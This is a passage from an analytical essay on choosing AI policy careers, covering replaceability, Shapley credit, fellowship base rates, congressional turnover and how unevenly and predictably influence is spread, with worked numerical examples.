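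The two corrections partly offset each other, because the more certain it is that Bob would have done the job, the more certain it is that Amy has freed him for other work.

The last term counts only if Bob shares Amy's aims and has somewhere useful to go. In the 80,000 Hours interview *Benjamin Todd on what the effective altruism community most needs*, Todd accepted that a displaced candidate may add little when good posts are scarce. A runner-up for the congressional job who goes to work on farm subsidies instead adds nothing to AI policy. The think tank's runner-up is more likely to apply for another AI job, so displacement should raise R more at the think tank than in Congress.

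The essay's comments include a similar claim that helpers may have a large impact by freeing skilled colleagues' time. The reply was that an equally good assistant would have freed the same time. The graduate may give the office's legislative director more hours for drafting by answering letters, but only the hours beyond what another junior aide would have saved count towards her impact.

All these adjustments fit into one expression:

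R = 1 − p × (q − f)

Here p is the chance that someone else would have filled the post, q is what that person would have achieved in it, and f is the net gain from what that person does instead, including any later links in the chain. Both q and f are measured as fractions of the graduate's own effect. In the six-unit example, p is 1, q is 0.8 and f is 0.4, so R is 0.6.

### Different priorities in the same job

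Two candidates can be equally competent and still use a job differently. In the online discussion of British civil service careers, the questioner doubted that being slightly better than the next-best candidate could do much good. Someone replied that most of the available impact usually lies outside the job description. On this view, an applicant should ask whether the runner-up would also have noticed problems nobody had asked them to solve.

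The civil servant with the budget estimate said an official might have an advantage from knowing that the government spends too little time on unlikely but severe risks, caring enough to say so repeatedly, and having the contacts to get a response. Competence then multiplies the effect of having chosen the right problem. The questioner thought officials with unusual beliefs about how soon advanced AI will arrive might have this kind of advantage in technology policy, but not in an aid department where everyone already wanted to reduce poverty.

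The policy professional's essay gives the example of an official who suggests that a pandemic strategy should cover laboratory leaks and bioterrorism as well as natural outbreaks. Colleagues might readily agree but not have thought of it themselves. A commenter on the essay goes further, saying that the most impactful civil service job would be one they created themselves after a long time in the same policy area.

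If these accounts are right, the same person has a different R for each outcome. R might be 0.1 for processing licence applications on time and close to one for an audit requirement that no other candidate would have proposed. It can exceed one when the runner-up would have pushed in the opposite direction. If the graduate would raise a law's chances by two percentage points and the runner-up would have lowered them by one, the difference is three points and R is 1.5. This is most likely in elected office and political appointments, where finalists may openly disagree.

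The evidence comes from people who chose these careers and remember their own initiatives. They can't easily observe whether a successor would have had the same idea. Priorities are also less unusual among candidates when an employer selects for them. Someone worried about advanced AI might stand out in a general civil service intake, but probably not among the finalists for a fellowship on AI policy. Working outside the job description also carries risks, and the person who recommended it advised checking such plans with trusted colleagues.

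### Bringing a law forward

A law that one person secures this year might otherwise have passed next year. Suppose a testing law would prevent $50 million of harm a year for 20 years, or $1 billion in total, and would lapse on the same date whenever it passed. The value of securing it now depends on the alternative:

| What would have happened without her | Value of securing the law now |
|---|---|
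| It never passes | $1 billion |
| It passes a year later at half strength | $525 million |
| It passes a year later unchanged | $50 million |

In the middle row, the weaker law would have prevented $25 million of harm a year for 19 years, or $475 million, which leaves a difference of $525 million. If she only brings the law forward by a year, she achieves a twentieth of what she would have achieved by causing it.

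She won't know which row is true, but she can weight them by probability. With a 30 per cent chance that the law would never have passed, 10 per cent for the weaker version and 60 per cent for a simple delay, securing it now is worth $382.5 million on average. Nearly four-fifths of that comes from the first row, so she would gain more from refining her estimate of the chance that the law would never have passed than from working out whether the delay would have been 10 months or 14.

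Passing the law a year earlier can be worth much more if the harm is concentrated. If half the harm would come in the first year, perhaps because companies were about to release an unusually dangerous model, the earlier law would be worth $500 million. It could also be worth less, since legislators who wait a year may write a better law.

There are few published estimates of speed-ups. 80,000 Hours typically assumes that it brings a change in someone's career forward by one to three years, but that assumption is about careers and can't be used to estimate how long a law would have taken. As a rough example for laws, California's SB 53 followed the veto of SB 1047 by a year, so signing SB 1047 would have brought regulation forward by about a year. It would also have added the difference in value between SB 1047's testing and liability rules and SB 53's transparency duties.

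These adjustments belong in V. C is already a difference in probability, so it allows for the chance that the law would have passed this year without the graduate. But if the law doesn't pass this year, it may pass later, so V should be the average gain from having it now, which is $382.5 million instead of $1 billion. This lowers the estimates for her two offers from $300,000 to about $115,000 and from $240,000 to about $92,000. Lowering R as well, on the grounds that the law was coming anyway, would make the same adjustment twice.

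### Sharing credit for a joint result

Suppose a bill can pass only with the support of a sponsor, a committee chair and the governor. Each gets 100 per cent of the counterfactual credit, so the total is 300 per cent. If two advocacy groups both lobbied the governor, and either would have succeeded alone, then removing one changes nothing and each gets zero. 80,000 Hours argues that totals above 100 per cent are fine in principle, because each figure correctly measures what would have changed without one participant. However, the figures can't be used as shares of a total.

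Shapley values can. For participant i among n participants, the average over every order of joining is:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

The sum covers every group S that does not contain i, including the empty group. |S| is the number of people in S, and v(S) is what they would achieve by themselves. The fraction is the proportion of orders in which exactly the members of S come before i.

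The three politicians can join in six orders. The sponsor completes the set only when joining last, which happens in two of them, so the sponsor's share is a third, as is each of the others'. Whichever of the two advocacy groups joins first adds the whole result. Each joins first in one of the two possible orders, so each gets half.

Sempere makes the same comparison for Newton and Leibniz, who invented calculus independently. Neither gets any counterfactual credit for it, although together they produced it. He argues for the Shapley value because it is the only rule that satisfies four reasonable conditions. The shares must sum to the total, interchangeable people must get equal shares, someone who never adds anything must get nothing, and credit for separate steps must add up.

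He also argues that people who pursue Shapley credit do better as a group. Suppose 20 people can either join a project that needs all of them and produces 100 units, or work alone and produce 10 units each. Each would get 100 units of counterfactual credit for the joint project, so if they pursue counterfactual credit, they all join and produce 100 units in total. Each would get only five units of Shapley credit for it, so if they pursue Shapley credit, they work alone and produce 200. But this works only if they can switch together. If one person leaves while the other 19 stay, the group loses 100 units and gains 10, which is the same mistake as leaving Parfit's joint rescue.

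Shapley shares also depend on whom we count. In one of Sempere's examples, a charity sends reminders that lead to 500,000 more vaccinations. If the government counts as one participant, the charity's share is 250,000. If it counts as 10 agencies, all of them necessary, the charity's share is about 45,000. If we count only Wiener and Newsom as necessary to SB 53, each gets half. If we also count each of the three sponsoring groups as necessary, every share drops to a fifth, although nobody would have acted differently.

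The method also applies to hiring. Sempere imagines a job worth 100 units and seven equally good applicants with nothing else to do. Each applicant's counterfactual credit is zero. The Shapley value gives 87.5 units to the employer and about 1.8 to each applicant. (The published figures, 85.7 and 2.4, are correct for six applicants.) This split supports giving a lot of credit to whoever created the post, which should interest a funder of fellowships. But it doesn't help an applicant decide whether to accept, because accepting changes nothing if six others are just as good.

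### One person's decision and a group's

Which measure to use depends on whose choices are still open. 80,000 Hours describes two organisations that must each spend $6 to raise a total of $10 for charity. Each can truthfully claim to raise $10 for $6, but a donor who pays for both spends $12 to raise $10. A donor deciding about both should therefore fund neither. But if one organisation has already spent its $6, the donor should fund the other, because another $6 raises the whole $10. Crediting each organisation with its Shapley share of $5 gives the right answer in the first case but the wrong one in the second, unless we treat the money already spent as fixed.

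The philosopher Toby Ord made this objection in reply to Sempere. As quoted in the discussion of *Cooperative or Competitive Altruism, and Antisocial Counterfactuals*, he would use the Shapley value only when other people's decisions are "still 'live'". The essay's author answers that for large funders, those decisions are nearly always live, because other funders adjust their spending in response.

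The essay's example is three teams developing a vaccine, each with an independent 50 per cent chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeds is 87.5 per cent, but each team has only a 12.5 per cent chance of being the sole success. If all three judged their work by that figure, they might all give up on something clearly worth doing. A commenter replied that 12.5 per cent is correct only if the other two teams will certainly go ahead. If the other teams' decisions depend on the same calculation, the figure is wrong, and three teams with the same goal should talk to each other.

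In the commenter's example, success is worth eight units and each team uses two. One or two teams produce a net gain of two units, while three produce a net gain of one. Each of the three still has a Shapley value of a third of a unit, so if teams join whenever their value is positive, one too many will join. Another commenter objected that teams should compare joining with their other options, not with doing nothing. That's fair, but to make that comparison they need to know the joint results of the different combinations, and they can then choose the best one without dividing credit.

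In *Doing good together* (separate from the 80,000 Hours article), Hilary Greaves accepts that people should coordinate but thinks it unnecessary to claim that groups are agents in their own right. A fellowship with 20 graduates to place can therefore compare whole sets of placements, while each graduate still makes her own decision. If the graduate with two offers is choosing alone and everyone else's plans are settled, she needs to estimate the marginal difference she would make.

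### Choosing R

An applicant can learn something about R by asking the employer. 80,000 Hours suggests asking employers what they would do if they couldn't hire you, and *Replaceability concerns and possible responses* recommends asking the hiring manager what your counterfactual impact might be. That advice is for organisations in the effective altruism movement, where the question is familiar. A congressional office might find the question odd, and any employer that has just made an offer has a reason to flatter the applicant. More specific questions, such as whether the office would readvertise the post and what the last two people in it worked on, should produce better evidence.

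She also has to estimate R for the right job. The influential position in A may be 10 years away, and her rivals for it will be other people who have risen that far. She can learn little about them by looking at the runner-up for the junior post.

Three sets of invented values for p, q and f give an idea of the range:

| Situation | p | q | f | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar runner-up, who leaves AI policy | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.10 |
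| Weaker runner-up, who finds useful work elsewhere | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.55 |
| Rare skill, unusual priorities, post might stay empty | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.88 |

In the 80,000 Hours interview, Todd used the same ratio of true to apparent impact and guessed that competition for jobs reduces it to about 0.5 on average. A full analysis would also cover diminishing returns, differences in ability that salaries don't reflect, and what displaced candidates do. He thought this was too complicated for most decisions and advised people to focus on personal fit, career capital and the quality of the organisation, because a 50 per cent correction is small compared with the other uncertainties.

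For a funder who doesn't know V to within a factor of 10, Todd is right. But while W and V cancel out of the graduate's comparison, R doesn't. If the law is again valued at $1 billion, her expected impact is $600,000 × R in Congress and $300,000 × R at the think tank. Across the table's range for R, the congressional job's expected impact runs from $60,000 to $528,000. If R is 0.8 at the think tank, Congress is the better choice only if R there is above 0.4. We assumed 0.5 earlier, but a capable runner-up with similar views on AI could easily lower R in Congress to 0.3, which would make the congressional job worth $180,000, compared with $240,000 for the think tank.

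## Estimating the chance of reaching an influential position

We assumed earlier that A, the graduate's chance of holding an influential position when it matters, was 10 per cent in Congress and 20 per cent at the think tank. A better estimate would start from a base rate, the share of people who began in a similar position and got where she wants to go. Base rates are easiest to find for fellowships, because these programs have a clear point of entry and count their entrants.

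### Places and applicants

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, runs a three-month AI policy fellowship. In 2025 it chose 29 fellows from over 5,600 applicants, or about one in 190. Its first cohort, in 2024, had twelve fellows. IAPS expects to choose up to 45 for 2027, according to *AI Policy Fellowship Spring 2027*. If 5,600 people applied for those places, about one in 125 would get in.

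Figures on how many people other programmes turn away are harder to find. The Horizon Institute for Public Service had placed more than 80 fellows since 2022 and was placing another 35 in 2026, according to its job advertisement *Senior Program Associate, Accelerator Fellowship*. TechCongress, which places technologists in congressional offices and committees, took 15 in January 2026 and has placed nearly 140 since 2015, according to Khan's *11 Years of TechCongress Recruitment & Selections*. Khan describes how the programme chooses fellows but does not give the number of applicants.

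GovAI, a research centre founded in Oxford, also runs seasonal fellowships in which people research a governance question of their choice (*Summer Fellowship 2025 Wrap Up*). At least two of the people listed in IAPS's *2025 AI Policy Fellows* had already held GovAI fellowships, so adding up the places at several programmes counts some people twice. The figures are also mostly American. IAPS placed one 2025 fellow with the European team of The Future Society, an AI governance organisation, but one placement doesn't give a base rate for reaching the European Commission.

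The average acceptance rate may differ greatly from any one applicant's chance. Suppose 500 of the 5,600 IAPS applicants were serious contenders and won 27 of the 29 places. Their chance would be 5.4 per cent, and everyone else's would be 0.04 per cent. Applicants learn which group they are in as they advance. IAPS follows the written application with a task and a recorded interview, then a live interview. TechCongress tells candidates how many people it is interviewing in each round, so someone who hears that 45 people remain for 15 places can start from one in three and ignore the original number of applicants. Applying to four programmes helps less than it would if their decisions were independent, because they look for similar people and a rejection from one is evidence that the others may reject the applicant too.

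Some eligibility rules reduce the chance to zero, whatever the applicant's merits. According to its *Application & Fellowship Resources*, TechCongress accepts only US citizens and immigrants covered by DACA, a programme for people who arrived as children. Many national security posts require a clearance, which the government normally grants only to citizens. Horizon places junior fellows only in think tanks. These fellows typically have no PhD and less than three years of full-time work, so if the graduate turned down her congressional offer, she probably couldn't use Horizon to get into Congress straight away.

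### What happens to fellows afterwards

Horizon reports in its 2026 call for applications, which Binghamton University reposted, that over 90 per cent of its alumni have moved into full-time policy or government jobs. Horizon Institute for Public Service's *2026 Horizon Fellowship*, the previous year's call, gives nearly the same figure. U.S. Digital Corps' *USDC Celebrates Third Anniversary* (2024) reports that 95 per cent of the first cohort of this federal fellowship for early-career technologists chose to stay in government.

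The share is lower when a programme counts a more specific outcome. In a job advertisement, TechCongress says that over two-thirds of its fellows stay in the public sector. But when it had placed 123 fellows in Congress, 30 (24 per cent) had become full-time congressional staff. For someone who wants to influence legislation from inside Congress, 24 per cent is the more useful figure, although some of the other fellows may have found equally influential jobs in agencies.

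None of these figures measures how often people reach senior posts. Horizon began placing fellows in 2022, so even its earliest alumni have had only about four years to advance. A job in policy also may not involve any influence over AI policy, and the 90 per cent includes alumni whose reports go unread as well as those who draft export controls.

Horizon also matches nearly 100 per cent of its fellows with hosts, and most fellows receive several offers. But Horizon pays the fellow's salary, so a host gets a full-time specialist for free. A better test of how much an office values a fellow is whether it hires the person with its own money, although some fellows may leave because they don't want a pay cut. The base salary for a mid-level Horizon fellow is $130,000, while the median House staffer earned $70,882 in 2025, according to LegiStorm's *Congress and State Legislatures 2025 in Review*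 (2026).

Programmes also choose people who were already likely to succeed. IAPS lists 27 fellows for 2025. Five were senior fellows, and four of those had worked in government. One had spent over a decade there, including at the White House National Security Council. Another had led the team that advised Britain's finance minister on Covid-19. If either returns to a senior post, the fellowship may have contributed little.

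### What a fellowship adds

*Horizon Institute for Public Service* is an outside assessment of Horizon by Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on giving. The charity's researchers interviewed several current and former fellows and other people in Washington policy. All the fellows interviewed said Horizon had meaningfully affected their decision to enter public service, and all planned to continue. Everyone who had finished the fellowship by then had stayed in policy or public service. Founders Pledge called Horizon one of the best bets for supporting new talent in the field, but said it was "too early to confidently evaluate" the effect on careers.

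The interviews are reasonable evidence that fellows found the programme useful, but they can't show what the fellows would have done without it. Founders Pledge's page doesn't mention any interviews with rejected applicants. Fellows also have reasons to praise a programme that has just paid them well and introduced them to Washington.

A fellowship could make a difference by getting people past the hiring process. The People Lab's *Getting your foot in the door* (2025) reports that federal agencies take an average of 98 days to hire someone, more than twice as long as private employers. A capable engineer might give up and take another job. For private donors, the cost of each person added to the field depends heavily on the size of this effect. Suppose 90 per cent of a cohort of 35 stay in policy. If 70 per cent would have done so anyway, the programme has added seven people to the field.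 At about $150,000 per fellow for a year's salary and stipends, that is $750,000 per additional person. If 85 per cent would have stayed anyway, it is $3 million.

A study could measure the difference a programme makes to applicants' careers by following finalists just above and just below the cut, such as the ten lowest-scoring people who received offers and the ten highest-scoring people who didn't. The two groups should be very similar, since a slightly different panel might have reversed some of the decisions. Researchers would look up everyone's jobs after five and ten years in public records, because disappointed applicants might ignore a survey. They would count people who declined an offer in the offer group, because those who accept may be more committed. The comparison would be more reliable if the programme chose among the 20 by lottery.

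The main obstacle is the number of people the study would need. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference between 80 and 60 per cent staying in policy, it would need about 80 people in each group, or eight years of cohorts. To have the same chance of detecting a rise from 5 to 10 per cent in the share reaching senior posts, it would need about 430 in each group. That would take one programme 43 years, so several programmes would have to pool their records. Some applicants who narrowly missed a place would also win one the following year or join another fellowship, which would make the measured effect smaller. The result would apply to borderline candidates, who may benefit more or less than the strongest ones.

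### Turnover in Congress and the White House

After entering the field, a person has to advance and still be there when a decision comes up. The Senate Employment Office's *Position Descriptions* divides jobs in senators' offices into administrative, legislative, communications and constituent services, and only legislative jobs lead directly to work on bills. According to 80,000 Hours, staffers usually move next to committee or leadership staff, once they have enough seniority and the right contacts. Others leave to gain expertise and come back at a higher level.

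People move through these jobs quickly. Most positions in House members' offices turn over about every two years, according to a draft report by the Select Committee on the Modernization of Congress. The Congressional Research Service examined House committees between 2006 and 2016 and found that professional staff members, who handle much of the policy work, had held their positions for a median of two years. On average, about 18 per cent had held them for five years or more, but only 6 per cent of those with the minority title had. These figures are old and measure time in one position, so the count restarts after a promotion. They come from annual counts of current staff, many of whom would stay longer, but the counts also miss anyone who arrived and left between them.

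High turnover makes an influential post easier to get but harder to hold at the right moment. Suppose 200 people compete for 20 such posts over 20 years. If each holder stays for two years, there are 200 turns, enough for everyone to have one. But only 20 of the 200 are in post at any given time, so the average A is 10 per cent. These numbers come from a 2019 argument by 80,000 Hours about how many people should enter the field. If 1,000 people now compete for 20 posts, the average A is 2 per cent. The number of posts has probably grown too, but applicants who each expect a 10 per cent chance should check whether there are enough posts for all of them to be right.

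Party control affects who gets influential positions. LegiStorm, a company that tracks congressional staff, calculates a turnover index weighted by salary. A score of 0.5 means that staff earning half of an office's salaries leave in a year. In 2025 the average was 0.72 in the House and 0.29 in the Senate. Turnover was nearly 75 per cent higher in Republican House offices than in Democratic ones, largely because staff moved into the new administration. These moves were often promotions, and they opened jobs for the people next in line. Those people also faced outside competition, since 76 lobbyists went to work in government for Republicans that year.

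Many staff leave for the opposite reason. LegiStorm counted 755 former congressional employees who registered as lobbyists in 2025, over 45 per cent more than in 2024. New America's *Congressional Capacity Brief* found that about half of the staff who planned to move to the private sector wanted to lobby.

A staffer can also lose her job abruptly if her member retires or is defeated, according to the Congressional Research Service. By March 2026, 69 members of Congress, about one in eight, had said they would leave their seats after the election, according to WYSU's *The record-setting pace of retirements from Congress continues, led by Republicans* (2025, updated March 2026). The graduate should therefore ask whether the member she would work for is likely to run again and win.

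White House jobs are even less secure. Washington Examiner's *Trump White House sees high turnover rate in second term* reports that 66 per cent of the most senior advisers in Donald Trump's first term left within two years. If departures were equally likely each year, an adviser had about a 58 per cent chance of staying at least one year. Kathryn Dunn Tenpas, who tracks these departures, told WYSU (2026) that most in 2025 were promotions and that far fewer people resigned under pressure than in 2017. But many National Security Council officials, who held some of the posts most relevant to chip controls, were exceptions. A person who depends on political appointments may also have no influence for four or eight years after the other party wins the presidency.

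### From application to committee staff

These figures can go into a chain of conditional probabilities, in which each step assumes the person has completed the earlier ones. The example below is for someone who applies for a congressional fellowship and hopes to be on a committee's staff when the committee decides on an AI bill.

| Step | Chance, given the earlier steps | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Wins a congressional fellowship | 0.02 | Guess, for an applicant well above the IAPS average |
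| Becomes full-time congressional staff | 0.24 | 30 of 123 TechCongress fellows |
| Gets a committee post covering AI within ten years | 0.25 | Guess |
| Is in that post when the committee decides | 0.30 | About three years in the post out of ten |

The product is 0.00036, or about one in 2,800. For someone who already has the fellowship, the chance is 1.8 per cent. It rises to 7.5 per cent for a fellow who has joined the permanent staff, and to 30 per cent for someone who has the committee post. An estimate of A therefore means little unless it includes the starting point. The 0.25 must also be the rate among former fellows who stayed in Congress. Using the rate among all fellows, which would be lower, would double-count the people who left.

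The graduate already has an offer of a staff job, so she can skip the first two steps. But she would start in a more junior role and with less expertise than most former TechCongress fellows, so 0.15 may be a better guess for her chance of reaching the committee. A would then be 4.5 per cent (0.15 × 0.30), less than half the 10 per cent we assumed.

But this chain covers only one route. She might instead join the leadership's staff, or move to the Commerce Department and write the rules there. Since she can hold only one of these jobs when the decision comes, the probabilities can be added. If the other routes add four percentage points, her total is 8.5 per cent. Long chains tend to give answers that are too low because people leave out the alternatives, and each extra step is another chance to be too pessimistic. With the original values for the other factors, the congressional job matches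 the think tank when A is 8 per cent, so a few points from other routes could decide the comparison. The think tank's 20 per cent needs to be checked in the same way, and it might change too.

### Adjusting for one person's record

The graduate knows some machine learning, which most junior staffers don't. To adjust the base rate, she can convert it to odds and apply Bayes' rule:

New odds = old odds × (share of successful people with the trait ÷ share of unsuccessful people with it)

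A 15 per cent chance of reaching the committee is odds of 0.15 to 0.85, or 0.176. Suppose 40 per cent of the staffers who got such posts had a technical background, compared with 20 per cent of those who tried and failed. The ratio is two, so her odds double to 0.353 and her chance becomes 26 per cent.

She should then adjust for what she lacks in the same way. If she has never worked on a campaign, and that experience is more common among people who succeed, the ratio might be 0.7. That lowers her chance to about 20 per cent, and the committee route gives her an A of 6 per cent instead of 4.5. People who adjust only for their strengths will always end up above the base rate, which can't be true of everyone.

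The adjustment also depends on which group's base rate she used. Technical knowledge sets her apart from ordinary junior staff but not from TechCongress fellows, who were chosen for it. If she had started from the fellows' base rate, doubling her odds for technical knowledge would count it twice. Good grades and strong references deserve little or no adjustment, since most of her competitors have them. Related traits, such as a computer science degree and an internship at an AI company, need one combined ratio.

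Once she starts work, her progress is better evidence of her chances than her CV. If she is still answering letters after three years while people hired alongside her are drafting bills, she should lower her estimate considerably. If the legislative director has begun sending her to negotiate with committee staff, she has good reason to raise it.

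## How unevenly influence is spread, and whether it can be predicted

In A, so far, an influential position is something the graduate either reaches or doesn't. But one committee aide may settle the terms of a chip export law while another with the same title spends two years on hearings that lead to nothing. Many people who advise on policy careers believe that a small minority of people in these careers has most of the influence. If they are right, the typical entrant has much less influence than the average, and the value of the career path depends on rare cases that are easy to overlook or exaggerate.

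The British civil servant who divided the budget among policy staff put numbers on this belief, presenting them as guesses. Perhaps 1 per cent of officials in policy-relevant roles have more impact than someone who gives £30,000 a year to highly effective charities. The share might be 10 per cent among officials in the effective altruism movement, whose members try to do as much good as they can.

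### How concentrated output is in other work

In a heavy-tailed distribution, a small fraction of cases accounts for a large part of the total. In 2021, Max Daniel, now at Coefficient Giving, and Benjamin Todd reviewed research on how common such distributions are. Their review, *How much does performance differ between people?*, compares fields by the share of output that comes from the top 1 per cent of performers, which would be 1 per cent if everyone performed equally.

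| Output | Share from the top 1% |
|---|---|
| Simple jobs, such as mail carrier | 3.0% |
| Medium-complexity jobs, such as cook | 3.7% |
| Papers by career scientists | 4.0% |
| Citations of career scientists | 7.2% |
| World income, 2005 | 21% |
| Weeks on the *New York Times* fiction bestseller list | 46% |
| Equity value of start-ups funded by Y Combinator | over 80% |

The figures for cooks and for scientists' papers are nearly the same, although the first comes from a normal distribution and the second from a heavy-tailed one. Daniel and Todd therefore advise asking how heavy a distribution's tail is rather than whether it is heavy-tailed. A commenter on the review added that if two normally distributed traits with the spread of IQ scores are multiplied together, the top 1 per cent produce only about 1.6 per cent of the total. So even if policy success depends on several traits multiplied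 together, it does not have to be highly concentrated.

The largest shares are also the least certain. The 46 per cent for bestsellers comes from a curve fitted by one software package, and a curve fitted by another implied 71 per cent. The shares also depend on who is counted in the group. A study of AI policy that included every rejected fellowship applicant would find influence more concentrated than a study of committee staff, because it would include thousands of people with almost no influence.

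Todd's summary of the review for 80,000 Hours, *How much do people differ in productivity?*, lists features of work that tend to concentrate output, including results that can grow without limit, complex and autonomous work, and success that leads to more success. Policy work has some of these. A law can bind every AI company in a country, and an aide who gives good advice once will probably be asked again. Work that fails if any one step fails also magnifies small differences. If getting an audit clause into law takes ten steps, someone with a 90 per cent chance at each step succeeds 35 per cent of the time, while someone with an 80 per cent chance succeeds 11 per cent of the time.

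But junior staff have little autonomy, and nobody can raise a bill's chance of passing by more than 100 percentage points. If a typical lead staffer adds two points, no one can have more than 50 times that staffer's influence on the bill. Larger gaps between people would have to come from working on more decisions or more important ones.

Other commenters objected that results exaggerate the differences in people's ability. The top 1 per cent of authors in the bestseller data stay on the list more than 25 times as long as the median author, but they needn't be 25 times as talented, because popular books attract more readers. One commenter applied this to research funding, arguing that even if the best scientist gets 1,000 more citations than the second-best, the second-best might have done nearly as good work. Similarly, two think-tank analysts might write equally good reports on chip controls,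 but the one whose report reaches the White House first could have nearly all the influence.

### Whether anyone can spot the top people beforehand

Lottery winnings are extremely concentrated, but every ticket has the same chance. A person choosing a career, or a funder choosing fellows, therefore needs to know how concentrated influence is ex ante, not ex post. Suppose that influence is the product of a measurable trait X and independent luck L. Then:

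Expected influence, given X = X × the average of L

The predictions are exactly as concentrated as X, no matter how concentrated luck is. If X is a normally distributed exam score, the best scorers can expect somewhat more influence than others, but not hundreds of times more, even if a few people end up with most of the influence. Daniel and Todd still guess that predictable heavy tails are common in complex work, but they became slightly less confident of this during the review.

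The best evidence that influence can be predicted comes from science. In a model based on physicists' careers, each paper's citations are the product of the scientist's ability, which stays constant, and luck. Luck accounts for most of the variation between single papers, but it largely averages out over a career. Over 50 papers, the relative spread due to luck is a seventh of what it is for one paper. For an official who works on three major laws, the spread is still 58 per cent of what it is for one law. Even in science, predictions often fail. When researchers estimated ability from a scientist's first 20 papers, their forecast of a standard citation measure was off by more than two standard deviations for about 40 per cent of the most productive scientists.

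Selectors may be better at ruling people out. In a Canadian programme that rates inventions for a fee, 55 per cent of the highest-rated inventions succeeded commercially and none of the lowest-rated did. In Britain, the university someone attended strongly predicts whether they reach high office. More than half of cabinet members and over two-thirds of senior judges had studied at Oxford or Cambridge. But this doesn't show what people achieve in those posts, and it doesn't help much in choosing among the thousands who graduate from the two universities each year.

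Early success can greatly raise a person's odds of reaching the top even when most early achievers never get there. *Recent discoveries on the acquisition of the highest levels of human performance* (Güllich, Barth and colleagues, 2025) reviewed data on more than 34,000 top performers in sport, science, music and chess. It found that in sport, junior and adult international athletes were nearly 90 per cent different people, and 82 per cent of the juniors never reached that level as adults. Yet juniors who competed internationally had 49 times the odds of other young athletes of competing internationally as adults. A graduate who wins a prestigious fellowship may likewise have much better odds than other applicants of reaching the top and still probably never get there.

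Güllich and colleagues also found that the very best adults had tended to perform worse when young than those ranked just below them. This doesn't show that a slow start helps. Punditokraterne's *Selektions bias* (2025), a Danish blog post, quotes a critic, Michel Nivard, who argues that early and adult performance are positively correlated in the whole population, and that looking only at the elite reverses the correlation. Marginal Revolution's *How to rise to the very top?* (2025) raises the same doubt by pointing out that short players seem to do well in the NBA. Presumably a short player has to be exceptionally skilled to get in. Studying only senior White House staff could similarly make a weak CV look like an advantage.

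### Person, position and moment

Influence could be concentrated because some people are much better at policy work, because some jobs carry much more power, or because there is much more to decide at a few moments than at others. Dean Ball's influence on the AI Action Plan probably depended on all three. He arrived with most of his research done, his job put him in charge of the draft, and the president had already set a deadline.

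The Legislative Effectiveness Scores from the staff studies show how hard it is to separate these causes. Gerry Connolly, the top House member in the Congress of 2021 to 2023, scored 7.142, more than seven times the average, according to The Hill's *Which lawmakers were most effective in last Congress?* Since that was the highest score, the top 1 per cent of the House can't have held more than about 7 per cent of the total. That share is similar to the one for scientists' citations and far below the one for Y Combinator. But the scores cover only people who had already won a seat, and they measure the progress of bills, not how much a member changed a bill's chances.

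The most effective member of the next Congress, by the same measure, was Sam Graves, who chaired the House transport committee. The Office of Rep. Graves lists a law reauthorising the Federal Aviation Administration among his successes. Congress has to pass such a law every few years, and the committee's chair is its natural sponsor, so much of his score probably came from his position and the timing. John Curtis scored 4.293, more than many committee and subcommittee chairs, which suggests that the person mattered too. But in *Curtis Ranked Among MOST Effective Lawmakers in the 118TH Congress*, from the Office of Sen. John Curtis, he called the result "a tribute to my incredible staff", so his score may reflect their work rather than his own.

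Many of the top scorers had also done well in earlier Congresses, as Volden and Wiseman (2025) note in *Highlights from the New 118th Congress Legislative Effectiveness Scores*. This is evidence against pure luck, but a member may keep scoring highly because she still chairs the same committee. Volden and Wiseman's research centre also compares each member with a benchmark that allows for seniority, party control and committee chairs, which gives a better idea of what the person contributed than the raw score does. Members "exceed expectations" if they beat the benchmark by 50 per cent (Vanderbilt University, 2025).

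The House payroll study hints at concentration among staff too, though some of it reflects their job titles.

How much a group can gain depends on why influence is concentrated. If people differ greatly in ability, recruiting better ones adds influence. If some posts carry far more influence than others, filling one gains the group only the difference between what its candidate and the runner-up would do there. If some moments offer far more influence than others, the gain depends on having someone in place when one comes.

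### A log-normal example

To see how much prediction matters, suppose that influence follows a log-normal distribution, meaning that its logarithm is normally distributed. Such distributions tend to arise when many independent factors multiply. *On the nature of human performance in competitive endeavors* (Zhukov, Tsiamyrtzis and Pavlidis, 2026) gives some support for this assumption. It examines German fighter aces of the Second World War, American scientists' federal grants, and Olympic medals in swimming and fencing. In all five of its main datasets, a log-normal distribution fitted the upper part of the results better than a thinner-tailed model or a power law, in which a handful of people would dominate even more.

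Zhukov and colleagues interpret this as a sign that skill had a fair chance to accumulate. But luck can multiply in the same way, and they had no data on how many missions each pilot flew or how many grants each scientist applied for. The pattern also differed for biologists who won their first grants between 1996 and 2000, around the time the National Institutes of Health's budget doubled. The thinner-tailed model fitted that group best. Rapid growth in AI policy jobs might likewise spread influence more widely, although one group of biologists is weak evidence for that.

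The concentration of a log-normal distribution depends on σ, the standard deviation of the logarithm:

Share held by the top fraction = Φ(σ − z)

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and z is the number of standard deviations above the mean at which the top fraction begins (2.33 for the top 1 per cent). If σ is 2, the top 1 per cent hold Φ(−0.33), or 37 per cent, of all influence. Suppose a quarter of the variance in the logarithm of influence is predictable. The total variance is σ² = 4, so the predictable part has a variance of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. The 1 per cent who look best beforehand then hold Φ(−1.33), or 9 per cent, of all influence.

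| Group | Share of influence when ranked afterwards (σ = 2) | Expected share when ranked beforehand (σ = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Top 1% | 37% | 9% |
| Top 10% | 76% | 39% |
| Bottom half | 2% | 16% |

The two columns rank people differently. Only about 13 per cent of the people who look best beforehand end up in the actual top 1 per cent, though that is roughly 15 times the rate for everyone else. The shares also rest on the assumption that nobody's influence is negative, so they measure how much influence people have, not whether it does good.

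Both σ = 2 and the predictable quarter are invented. If half of the variance were predictable, the most promising 1 per cent would hold 18 per cent of the influence; if a tenth were, they would hold 4.5 per cent. The predictable share should also grow during a career. If the person accounts for a quarter of the variance, the position for half and timing for the rest, a funder choosing among students can predict only the person's quarter, while one choosing among officials whose posts are known can predict three-quarters. The most promising 1 per cent of those officials would hold 28 per cent of the influence, but they may need the funder's help less.

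The same model shows why the civil servant's guesses can't settle whether government work beats donating. Suppose 10 per cent of a group have more impact than the £30,000 donor. If σ is 2, the group's average impact is worth about £17,000 a year, so donating does more good. If σ is 3, the average is about £58,000, so government work does more.

### Deciding whether to aim for the top

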